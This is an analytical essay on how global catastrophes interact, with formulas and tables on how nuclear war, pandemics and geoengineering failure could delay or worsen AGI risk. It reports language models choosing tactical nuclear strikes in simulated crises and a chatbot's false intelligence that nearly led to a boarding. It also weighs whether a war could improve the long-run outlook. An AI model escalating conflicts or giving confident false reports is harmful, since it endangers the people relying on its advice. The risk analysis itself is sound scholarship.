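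Rebuilding civilisation would also be much easier than rebuilding the chip industry. A surviving region of 50 million people could probably restore farming, steelmaking and electricity within decades. It could hardly reproduce ASML's lithography machines, which depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. If survivors had to rebuild the chip industry from that level, AGI might arrive a century late even though civilisation had recovered.

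### How recent progress changes the delay

A simple model shows which losses matter most. Suppose that AGI needs more computing power than exists on the day of the war, and that without a war the stock would grow by a factor of *g* each year. The war leaves a share *s* of the stock and stops all new production for *R* years, after which growth resumes at the old rate. AGI then arrives late by

delay = R + ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g)

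If the stock triples each year, losing all American computing power (*s* = 0.28) adds 1.2 years to *R*. Losing China's as well (*s* = 0.18) brings the total added to 1.6 years. The time needed to restart production therefore matters much more than how many chips are destroyed, and a war that spares the factories causes little delay. The formula gives an optimistic estimate of the recovery. If AGI needs ten times the pre-war stock and the stock only doubles each year after the restart, losing the American chips adds about three years instead of 1.2.

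The formula leaves out how far away AGI is, which matters only if the surviving chips are already enough to build AGI, because the survivors would then not have to wait for new factories. Rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 has made that case more likely by improving AI systems and multiplying the number of chips. If total computing power keeps tripling each year, a war two years from now that destroyed 72% of it would still leave two and a half times as much as exists today.

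Trained models are even harder to destroy than chips, because a model is a file and copies of many models already exist on computers around the world. Old chips would also remain useful. Epoch AI found that a leading chip is typically last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release, but this is because better chips replace it. Survivors without better chips would keep using the old ones until those broke.

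Skilled people are more vulnerable, because many leading researchers live around a few cities that might be targets. Progress in AI also makes AI infrastructure a target. The post on Taiwan predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres if leaders come to see AGI as decisive during a war. Epoch AI's database lists 86 large sites, far fewer than the 2,030 warheads.

On balance, recent progress probably makes a short delay to AGI more likely and a long one less likely after a war that leaves some advanced economies working. It has little effect on the chance that AGI is never built, because a society cannot use chips and models if it cannot keep the hardware powered and repaired.

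### How strong the preclusion is for each war

The outcomes in the table's last column are judgements, while the evidence beside them consists of measurements of where the industry is and models of what a war would do.

| War | Main evidence | Likely outcome for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Industrial losses of 5% and 22%; maize harvest down about 7% | Hardly delayed |
| China and Taiwan, without nuclear weapons | Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips; estimates of 20 months to 15 years | Delayed by several years |
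| United States and Russia | World industrial output down at least 20%; severity of nuclear winter disputed | Delayed by a few years if the winter is mild, by decades if it is severe |
| United States and China, nuclear | About 82% of AI computing power and the Taiwanese factories at risk; no model of the whole war | Delayed by a decade or more |

None of these wars is likely to prevent AGI permanently, which limits how much preclusion can reduce the AGI risk. In the earlier example, the chance of war before AGI is 13% and the isolated AGI risk is 20%. If one war in 20 prevented AGI permanently and the rest only delayed it without changing its danger, the long-run risk would fall by 13% × 5% × 20%, or 0.13 percentage points. Even if 42% of the wars prevented it permanently, the risk would fall by only 1.1 points.

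Over a fixed period, where a delay past the end counts as prevention, the fall could reach 2.6 points.

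## How one catastrophe can make another more likely

Triggering raises the probability of the later catastrophe, the opposite of preclusion's effect. This increase doesn't always raise the total risk.

### The arithmetic of triggering

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe A and *q* the probability of catastrophe B if A does not happen. If A does happen, the probability of B changes to *q′*. Adding up the histories with and without A gives

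P(B) = (1 − p) × q + p × q′ = q + p(q′ − q)

Suppose a severe pandemic has a 10% chance of happening in some period, and the chance of a nuclear war is q = 5% without a pandemic and q′ = 15% after one. The overall chance of war is then 5% + 10% × (15% − 5%) = 6%. A pandemic would triple the chance of war, but the risk of one raises the overall chance by only one percentage point, because the pandemic probably won't happen. Preclusion is the special case in which q′ is zero, and independence is the case in which q′ equals q.

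The extra wars do not change the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they all follow a pandemic, which already counts as one. That chance is 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%. The independence formula gives the same 14.5% if the modeller enters 5% for war, and 15.4% with the actual 6%. Triggering is therefore no reason to think such a total is too low.

Separate submodels understate risk most clearly when a survivable disaster makes an unsurvivable one more likely, because the first disaster does not count towards the total. Suppose a modeller is adding up only existential catastrophes, and there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that civilisation would survive. An existential war has a 1% chance without a pandemic and a 4% chance after one. The overall chance of an existential war is 1% + 10% × 3% = 1.3%, so a submodel that leaves out pandemics and gives 1% misses almost a quarter of the risk.

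### Solar geoengineering and the double catastrophe

For most pairs of catastrophes, q′ is a guess. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) analyzes a case with a fairly clear mechanism.

Governments that fail to cut emissions may turn to solar geoengineering. They would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the surface, perhaps for as little as several billion dollars a year. But the particles fall out within about five years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If this stopped, temperatures would climb by about 2 °C per decade towards the level they would have reached without the particles. The climb would be faster if people had emitted more greenhouse gas in the meantime.

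A functioning society would have strong reasons to continue geoengineering, so q is close to zero. A collapse that destroys the ability to continue brings q′ close to one. The chance of the sudden warming is therefore roughly equal to the chance of such a collapse. A submodel of geoengineering that considered only political or technical reasons for stopping would miss nearly all of this risk.

If many countries could run the programme, only an enormous collapse would stop it. Baum and colleagues point out that neither world war would have stopped it, even with the 1918 influenza added to the first, because the United States and other countries kept their industrial capacity. If one country ran the programme against the wishes of the rest, a local war or a change of government might end it. Other countries could then take over, or phase the particles out slowly.

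Baum and colleagues' main example is a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity and ends trade between regions. Once fertiliser and fuel run out, the survivors farm by hand, as people did for thousands of years. Then the climate warms so quickly that farmers do not know what to plant, or have no seed for the crops that would now grow, and a few days of heat at the wrong time can ruin a harvest. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, although they thought the survivors might adapt and rebuild. If a nuclear war caused the collapse, smoke from burning cities would at first make up for the missing particles, and the survivors might then face rapid cooling followed by rapid warming.

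The paper turns this into a rule for deciding whether to start. Assume that geoengineering is harmless while it continues and that only a collapse would stop it. It then lowers the chance of permanently losing civilisation if

P(loss from climate change alone) > P(collapse) × [P(loss given collapse and sudden warming) − P(loss given collapse only)]

Suppose climate change alone has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation for good, and the sudden warming raises the chance that a collapse is permanent from 10% to 15%. With these invented figures, geoengineering reduces the risk only if the chance of a collapse is below 2%.

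The rule assumes that collapse is independent of geoengineering, because it uses the same probability of collapse with and without it. Baum and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. The programme might make society better able to withstand shocks, or it might cause conflict with countries such as Russia that could see warming as good for their farming and shipping.

Researchers also disagree about how serious and how manageable the sudden warming would be, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*. One objection is that the scenario requires a disaster that stops every capable country from flying planes or balloons for months or years, yet leaves enough of civilisation for the warming to destroy.

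### One cause behind two catastrophes

A common cause can look like triggering, as in the earlier example of hostile great powers. In that example, half of all histories are tense and half are calm, and the two catastrophes are independent within each kind of history.

| | Tense world | Calm world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| AGI catastrophe | 30% | 10% | 20% |
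| Both | 5.4% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

The chance of an AGI catastrophe is 28% in histories with a nuclear war (2.8% ÷ 10%) and 19% in histories without one. The chance is higher in histories with a war because the world is more likely to be tense in them, not because war triggers AGI catastrophes. In a tense world, the AGI risk is 30% whether or not there is a war.

If a better hotline stopped every nuclear war but left the hostility in place, the AGI risk would still be 20%. If diplomacy made every history calm, the AGI risk would fall to 10%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 27.2% to 11.8%. A modeller who puts 28% and 19% into the triggering formula would get the correct average of 20%, but would wrongly predict that the hotline reduces the AGI risk.

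The chance of both catastrophes exceeds the 2% that independence implies by

share tense × share calm × difference in war risk × difference in AGI risk

or 0.5 × 0.5 × 16% × 20% = 0.8 percentage points. The sign depends on the last two factors. If hostility led to export controls that slowed AI development and lowered the AGI risk, the two catastrophes would occur together less often than independence implies.

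In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord calls a condition that raises existential risk an existential risk factor. He took the idea from public health, where smoking and poor nutrition are risk factors for many diseases. One way to measure a risk factor is by how much total existential risk would fall without it. Ord estimated the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and guessed that it would be about a tenth lower if there were no great-power war in that time. That reduction is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate of the risk from nuclear war as a direct cause.

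Most of these 1.7 points are already in Ord's table, so they do not belong in an extra row. If a war between great powers led someone to release an engineered disease, the resulting catastrophe would be in the row for engineered pandemics. A list of causes and a list of risk factors divide the same total in different ways, and the shares of several risk factors can add up to more than 100%.

### Disasters that people could survive one at a time

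Animal species often die out from several causes together. The black-footed ferret nearly did, because it lost habitat while hunters and plague killed the prairie dogs it eats. People are much harder to wipe out, but a combination of disasters could still cause human extinction even if none of them would alone. Climate change might trigger a world war that would not otherwise have happened. A disaster might also require two failures, such as an AI system ordering a dangerous virus from a laboratory and the staff not recognising what they are making. Or a series of disasters might kill people in stages. For example, a nuclear war could leave survivors only in New Zealand, where an epidemic and a few natural disasters then leave too few for the population to survive.

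Separate submodels handle the New Zealand case worst. If a healthy civilisation would survive any one of the war, the epidemic and the natural disasters alone, each submodel gives an extinction risk of zero, and so does any formula that combines them. The true risk depends on how long the survivors remain vulnerable. If dangerous epidemics have a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of one within ten years of the war is 5%, and the chance within a hundred years is 39%.

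Having survivors in many places, a common reason for optimism, gives much less protection against extinction if a second disaster could threaten all of them at once. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 80 separate groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9 to the power of 80, or about 1 in 4,600. If there is also a 10% chance of a second worldwide disaster that raises each group's chance of dying out to 99%, the average chance for a single group rises only from 90% to 90.9%, but the chance of extinction rises to about 1 in 22.

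Lost resilience also weakens the argument that natural hazards pose little risk because humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for about 200,000 years. One standard formula estimates the annual probability of an event that has not happened in *n* years as 1/(3n), which is about 1 in 600,000 here. Ord and others rely partly on this survival record when they rate natural risks far below those from human activity.

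Humanity's record of surviving natural disasters comes almost entirely from people without cities, power grids or nuclear weapons. In 1859 a large solar storm disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years, and for most of human history they did no harm. A storm of that size could now damage electricity networks across whole regions. Humanity's long survival therefore limits how often natural events can be expected to kill everyone, but it is almost no guide to how often they could bring down an industrial civilisation.

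A natural event can also trigger a man-made catastrophe. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Asteroids that explode with the force of a nuclear weapon arrive every few years or decades, and between 1990 and 2018 seven such impacts led to some kind of military reaction. None of these incidents started a war, so the chance that any one of them would is probably small. That chance still belongs in a model of nuclear war, but a submodel of asteroids that counts only direct damage leaves it out.

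### AI in military decisions

AI could most obviously cause a nuclear war if a government gave it authority to launch weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents also agreed that people should take part in all major military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

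These promises do not cover the information people use to make decisions. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp explain that the Pentagon currently gives AI in nuclear operations a low priority and concentrates on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Errors in intelligence can also be dangerous. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe an American military report from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, which warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

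The report was false. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard format. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, considers this a more concrete route to human extinction than the rogue AI scenarios that worry the technology industry. Many more things would still have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to a nuclear exchange. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. To estimate q′, we would need to know whether AI makes false alarms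 more frequent or more convincing, and we can't learn that from a single incident.

Simulations provide more data, but their results are hard to translate into probabilities. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only one model chose it deliberately. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

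Jensen and colleagues found that models were much less likely to use nuclear weapons. They gave eight models many versions of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and almost all of these were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9% of answers. Part of the gap between the studies comes from their design, since a model has many turns to escalate in a game but only one in a benchmark question.

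Neither study had human players face the same situations, so neither shows whether advice from these models would make war more likely. The inconsistency of the answers is a more useful finding for a risk model. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Advice that changes from one run to the next adds uncertainty when leaders have little time to check it.

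AI could also threaten the weapons themselves. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials discuss the possibility that AI could make the oceans transparent, so that submarines could no longer hide. Countries that rely on submarines to retaliate might then feel pressure to strike first. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning that an autonomous system could disrupt a command network and leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The experts propose a hotline for AI incidents and a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. However, AI might also prevent some false alarms by improving the analysis of radar and satellite data, so it could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war overall.

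### Threats to attack a rival's AI projects

A country that expects AGI to give its rival a decisive advantage has a motive to attack before the rival finishes building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will disable threatening AI projects, and that fear of this will deter every state from pursuing them. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

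The idea has since entered policy debate in Washington. In August 2026 the think tank CNAS published a report on what the United States could do if China were about to develop AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, lists sabotage, cyberattacks and, as the final and most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, a Chinese state media commentary, likened such talk to terrorism and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons.

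*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. None of these led to nuclear war, but they are weak evidence about an attack on China because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The likely benefit is also limited, since an attack that spares the chip factories causes little delay.

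*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an unrestrained race to AGI raises the risk of nuclear escalation even without threats, but cannot determine whether the race or the threats raise it more.

### AI catastrophes without loss of control

People might also use AI that they fully control to design a disease or fight a nuclear war. In one estimate from May 2023, such cases account for about half of the existential risk from AGI. The same estimate puts the chance of an AGI-related catastrophe at 26%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

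| | Loss of control | No loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AGI catastrophes | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Share from which humanity never recovers | 63% | 35% | 45% |
| Resulting existential risk | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |

The 26% comes from public forecasts on Metaculus, adjusted for the chance that AGI arrives in time. The other figures are judgements. The forecasters considered how intense the competition is, how quickly AI improves, whether one system or several lead, and whether the AI has safe goals. They assigned a probability to each combination and to recovery.

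The conclusion that the risk is evenly split depends heavily on the 35%. The forecasters assumed that a disease which killed 95% of humanity would be enough to cause a permanent collapse, because the survivors would lack easily accessible fossil fuels. If only 10% of the catastrophes without loss of control were permanent, they would contribute 1.7 percentage points instead of 6 and make up less than a quarter of the total.

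Catastrophes of this kind are also easy to count twice or to miss. An AI submodel and a pandemic submodel can both include a virus that someone designed with AI, or both can omit it because the builders of each assume the other covers it.

### When triggering outweighs preclusion

For a war that comes before AGI, both effects fit into one value of q′. Let *r* be the chance that the survivors still build AGI within the period, and *s* the chance of an AGI catastrophe if they do. Then q′ = r × s, and the war makes an AGI catastrophe more likely only if

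r × s > q

Suppose that *q*, the risk of an AGI catastrophe without a war, is 20%. If 95% of wars only delay AGI and the model has no time limit, a war raises the risk if *s*, the chance that AGI built after a war causes a catastrophe, exceeds about 21%. If the model covers a fixed period and 90% of wars delay AGI beyond its end, *r*, the chance that AGI is built within the period after a war, is 10%. The risk after a war, *q′*, then cannot exceed 10% even if every AGI built after a war causes a catastrophe, so a war lowers the risk within the period. The same war can therefore raise the long-run AGI risk and lower the risk for the next few decades.

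Nobody has measured *s*. Survivors might have weaker institutions, stronger rivalries and a greater need for autonomous weapons, and the war might have killed many of the people who knew how to make AI safe. Survivors might also be more cautious about dangerous technology than people are now. Even a small increase in danger would outweigh permanent preclusion, so a nuclear war seems somewhat more likely than not to raise the long-run risk in histories where it occurs.

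If AGI comes first, it starts to affect the risk of nuclear war before it arrives. Suppose again that AGI arrives in 20 years, has a 20% chance of immediately ending civilisation, and otherwise doesn't affect the risk of war. This time, a race to build it triples the usual 0.6% hazard rate for war in the years just before AGI arrives.

| | War within 20 years | War within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
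| No AGI | 11.3% | 45.1% |
| AGI in year 20, no race | 11.3% | 38.4% |
| AGI in year 20 after a 5-year race | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| AGI in year 20 after a 10-year race | 21.3% | 45.3% |

Over 20 years, the race can only add wars, because AGI arrives just as the period ends. Over a century, an AGI catastrophe prevents more wars than a five-year race adds, and almost exactly as many as a ten-year race adds. The century figures for no AGI and for the ten-year race are therefore nearly the same, and a modeller who compared only those two might conclude that AGI and nuclear war are unconnected.

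The extra wars also reduce the AGI risk if each one stops AGI from arriving in year 20. The chance of an AGI catastrophe in that year is 17.7% without a race and 15.7% after a ten-year race. But a race probably also makes developers less careful. If it raised the isolated AGI risk from 20% to just 22.6%, the chance of an AGI catastrophe would return to 17.7%, and a nuclear war in the first 20 years would be almost twice as likely as without a race.

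## How an earlier catastrophe changes the harm of a later one

A modeller can have the right probability for every combination of catastrophes and still get the harm wrong, because a later catastrophe can destroy only what an earlier one left. For example, a nuclear war might remove 60% of humanity's future value, and an AGI catastrophe on its own might remove 70%. If the nuclear war happens first and the AGI catastrophe then removes 70% of the remaining 40%, the total loss is 88%. Adding the two separate losses would give 130%, which is impossible.

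The long-term harm of a nuclear war depends on how likely AGI was to destroy the same future without the war, even if no AGI catastrophe follows. Any estimate of that harm therefore includes an assumption about AGI, which the modeller may not be aware of making.

*Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures the harm of a catastrophe in a way that accounts for earlier ones. It defines the harm as the drop in the chance that humanity eventually flourishes, meaning that it lives among the stars for much of the universe's habitable lifetime. If the chance is 50% today, extinction removes all 50 percentage points, while a collapse that lowers the chance to 30% removes 20 points, or 0.4 "units of extinction".

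### A model with three probabilities

A small model shows how far the harm of a war can differ from an isolated estimate. It needs the same three inputs as the earlier comparison of triggering with preclusion, here without a time limit:

- *d* is the chance that AGI goes badly if there is no war.
- *r* is the chance that, after a war, civilisation recovers far enough to build AGI.
- *d′* is the chance that AGI goes badly if the survivors build it.

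The future is worth 1 if people build AGI and it goes well, and 0 if AGI goes badly or civilisation never recovers.

An isolated model of nuclear war ignores AGI. It values the future at 1 without a war and at *r* after one, so the loss is 1 − r. In the shared world, the future without a war is worth only 1 − d on average. After a war, people must both recover and get AGI right, so the future is worth r(1 − d′). The loss from the war is then

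(1 − d) − r(1 − d′)

With r = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the isolated loss is 0.40. The joint loss depends on how dangerous AGI would be after the war.

| d′ | Future after the war | Joint loss | Joint loss as a share of the 0.80 expected without a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 55% |

The isolated model can therefore be wrong in either direction. Rewriting the formula shows why:

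joint loss = (1 − r)(1 − d) + r(d′ − d)

The first part is the harm from failing to recover, reduced because AGI might have ruined the future anyway. The second is the change in AGI risk for survivors who do recover. The isolated model understates the harm only if *d′* is greater than d/r, which is one in three here. A war would therefore have to raise the AGI risk by more than two-thirds, from 20% to above 33%.

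When recovery is likely, a much smaller increase is enough. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the chance of recovering from a severe catastrophe at 95% or more with today's natural resources. If r = 0.95 and *d′* = 0.4, the joint loss is 0.23, and most of it comes from the more dangerous AGI. That is more than four times the isolated loss of 0.05, which makes a war seem hardly to matter in the long run.

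As the last column of the table shows, the isolated 40% is exactly right when a war leaves the AGI risk unchanged and the loss is measured against the future people can actually expect. But it can't be compared directly with the 20% loss from AGI, because the 20% is a share of a future without any AGI risk, while the 40% is a share of the 0.80 that remains after that risk is counted.

### What the model leaves out

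The model treats a bad AGI as the loss of everything, which some people dispute. *The standard case for delaying AI*, another forum post, points out that AI systems could build a civilisation across galaxies even after driving humanity extinct. If that civilisation were worth as much as a human one, the value of *d′* would not matter, and the loss from war would return to 0.40, its value in isolation. If it were worth half as much, the joint loss with *d′* = 0.4 would be 0.42 instead of 0.44.

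The researcher Carl Shulman took a position between these in a comment on a GiveWell post. He considered human extinction through AI much more likely than the end of technological civilisation, but thought the AI civilisation might be far less valuable than the alternative, or might not survive either. A bad AGI could be worse than nothing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), which gives priority to reducing suffering, predicts that most AGIs would spread suffering through the galaxy.

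A good AGI also might not solve everything. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* suggests that a world with benign AGI could be an accelerated version of today's, with many of the same dangers. Its author adds in the comments that every new generation of AI might raise the safety problem again. A single value of *d* cannot represent such repeated risks.

The recovery probability also omits further risks. Survivors who regained today's technology would also regain the means to destroy themselves, and they would have fewer easily accessible resources. The essay gives the example of a civilisation that needs 120 years from the invention of nuclear weapons to reach safety and is 80 years in. At a 0.1% annual risk of collapse, it has a 96% chance of surviving the last 40. If it collapses, its successor must start the 120 years again. If scarce resources make that period four times as long, the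 successor's chance of reaching safety is 62%, and if they make it 16 times as long, 15%.

Those multipliers are guesses, and the author considers even their order of magnitude hard to estimate. The author expects salvage from the ruins to help only a little. In the three-probability model, *r* must account for the chance of a second collapse on the way to AGI, so it can be well below the chance of rebuilding an industrial society.

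### Whether AGI would be more dangerous after a war

A civilization that regains its technology after a collapse may not regain the values and institutions that would make AGI safe. To separate the two, Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, asks readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours that collapse and then fully recover their technology. Readers then judge how many of these worlds end up with worse, similar or better values.

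In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead expects a catastrophe to change the world for the worse. As things stand, capable scientists in fairly open societies would probably build AGI, but after a catastrophe, less careful people might build it for an authoritarian government in a violent world. MacAskill similarly expects a less cooperative, less trusting and less morally open-minded culture. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to improve humanity's course.

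Haste in developing AGI is another reason to expect a higher *d′*. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that countries have developed nuclear weapons because of international conflicts. The United States began in the Second World War, India after its conflict with China, and Pakistan after losing to India in 1971. Wars bring public money for new weapons, a willingness to take risks to get them first, and hostility that makes agreements difficult. A government that had just fought a nuclear war could well rush to develop AGI for the same reasons.

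In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) disputes much of this. The places least affected by a nuclear winter would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Memories of democracy would last for at least a few generations, and communities that cooperate might survive better than those that loot. The societies that reindustrialise first would have the most influence, and some evidence suggests that inclusive institutions help long-run growth. OscarD still expects the world after a collapse to be less democratic than today's, but to have values of roughly similar quality.

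The post also offers some historical evidence, a list of 74 civilisations among which democracy arose independently about four times. The AI model Claude compiled and scored the list, with only a quick check of the borderline cases, and OscarD calls the evidence weak.

David Denkenberger replied with a concern from his own papers, that an AGI built at such a time could lock in values that would otherwise have been worse only temporarily. So *d′* depends on the state of the world when AGI arrives, and therefore on how long the war delays it. After a short delay, the people who control AGI would remember the war and might still be preparing for another. After a century, much of the hostility might have faded, although the new political system could be better or worse.

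The main argument for a lower *d′* is that a delay gives people more time to make AGI safe. A war might set back industry more than it sets back science and moral progress, so humanity would be more mature when it built AGI. Slower growth in computing power could also give researchers longer to study each generation of AI. But if researchers kept improving their methods while chips were scarce, AI could suddenly become much more capable once factories reopened. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists war and a surplus of computing power among the factors that could raise AI risk.

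Beckstead considered the extra time less valuable than it looks, because it is hard to know decades in advance what work a new technology will require, and much of the preparation gets easier as the technology approaches. Bostrom (2026) similarly assumes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that safety improves at a moderate rate until AGI exists, then very rapidly for some weeks or months while researchers study the real system, and more slowly afterwards. A war before AGI would add time to the first period, when progress is only moderate. It could also leave survivors too frightened of their rivals to pause once AGI exists, when safety work progresses fastest.

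A catastrophe might instead serve as a warning. Beckstead doubted that warnings carry over from one danger to another, since the 1918 influenza did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A commenter, Sören Mindermann, answered that influenza was not a failure of global coordination, and that a disaster caused by such a failure might teach people to cooperate on other threats. Beckstead was not persuaded, because coordination failures have probably contributed to many devastating wars, and those wars have not made it much easier to cooperate on climate change.

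The arguments for a higher *d′* seem stronger than those for a lower one if the delay is a few years, when distrust and military demand would be highest. The two sets of arguments are close to balanced if the delay is a century. A careful modeller would therefore try values of *d′* above and below *d*.

### The benefits a war would postpone

Bostrom expects that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* presents AI as a way out of a dangerous period that began with the bombing of Hiroshima.

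If that is right, survivors of a war would be exposed to the other dangers for longer. Suppose the war delays AGI by 100 years, and other catastrophes have a 0.2% chance each year of permanently ending civilisation. The chance of surviving the delay is about 82%, which lowers *r* from 0.6 to 0.49. With d′ = 0.2, the loss from the war rises from 0.32 to 0.41, slightly more than the isolated estimate.

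People alive today would also lose personally. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring cures for both. His simplest calculation compares an average of 40 remaining years of life without it to about 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when

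(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. When safety can improve with time, the best delay in most of his scenarios is under ten years. A war that delayed AGI by several decades would therefore be bad even for most of the people who survived it. The calculation depends on medicine working extremely well, and it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom also cites his own work from 2003, which found that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they reduce existential risk.

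### Baum's launch dilemma

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes an AGI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched. Without it, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from nuclear weapons, global warming or some other cause. Launching the AGI therefore raises humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 50%. Baum does not say whether launching it is the right choice.

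Baum compares the choice to Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and seriously ill might accept. Some American physicists faced a real choice of this kind in 1945, when they worried that the first nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere. They considered this extremely unlikely and went ahead in the middle of a war.

Survivors of a nuclear war might be like the sick gambler. A civilisation with a 5% chance of dying out should refuse a 50% risk from AGI, but survivors with a 60% chance might reasonably accept it. So *d′* could be higher than *d* even if the war hadn't changed people's values or abilities. Baum concludes that improving the general human condition is one way to reduce AGI risk, because it makes the gamble less attractive.

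The dilemma as stated leaves out the option of waiting. If the 60% risk is spread over a century at a constant hazard rate, humanity has about a 9% chance of not surviving a ten-year wait. Launching in year ten then gives better odds of survival than launching today if safety work has reduced the AGI risk from 50% to below 45%. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the hazard rate of the other dangers. With the numbers here, the first year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the AGI risk by at least half a percentage point.

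### When a catastrophe comes out as beneficial

The joint loss can be negative, which would mean that the expected future is better with the war than without it. With d = 0.2, r = 0.95 and d′ = 0.05, the future is worth 0.80 without a war and 0.90 after one. In general, this happens when

d′ < 1 − (1 − d)/r

The table gives the value that *d′* must stay below.

| AGI risk without a war (*d*) | Recovery 60% | Recovery 90% | Recovery 95% |
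|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Impossible | 11% | 16% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| 90% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

If the AGI risk is 20%, the delay must cut it by nearly half for a war with 90% recovery to break even. If the AGI risk is 90%, a tiny reduction is enough. Even with no reduction, a war with 60% recovery would then lower the expected value of the future by only 0.04 of a full future, because AGI would probably have destroyed that future anyway. A person's view of how bad nuclear war would be in the long run can therefore depend more on their pessimism about AGI than on their beliefs about nuclear weapons.

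Eliezer Yudkowsky considers it almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, so he asks governments to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, as quoted in Vice's *AI theorist says nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI*. He also wants them to be willing to bomb a data centre that violates a worldwide ban. The headline goes further than the quotation, in which he ranks two disasters to be prevented but does not recommend a war.

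Others have made the comparison without drawing that conclusion. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that some people would probably survive a nuclear war or a pandemic in bunkers, while a hostile superintelligence could search for the survivors. Mindermann comments that people who assume society will not be ready for AGI in time might see a large catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome, but calls that assumption debatable.

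### Objections to counting a war as a gain

The model gives no weight to the people a war would kill. In the worst case studied by Xia and colleagues, more than five billion people, well over half of humanity, would starve. For people alive today, that is far worse than a 20% chance that AGI kills everyone. The war is the better outcome only if the value of future generations outweighs those deaths. Critics of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, reject that way of counting. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects to treating nuclear war as a minor setback while counting AI as an extinction threat.

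The inputs are also far too uncertain to support such a conclusion. With *d* fixed at 20%, *r* ranging from 0.6 to 0.95, *d′* ranging from 0.05 to 0.4, and every combination equally likely, the war is beneficial in about 5% of combinations and the average loss is 0.20. A much higher *d* would change that result, but *d′* would then probably be higher too. If AGI is dangerous because the technical problem is very hard, it will still be very hard after a war.

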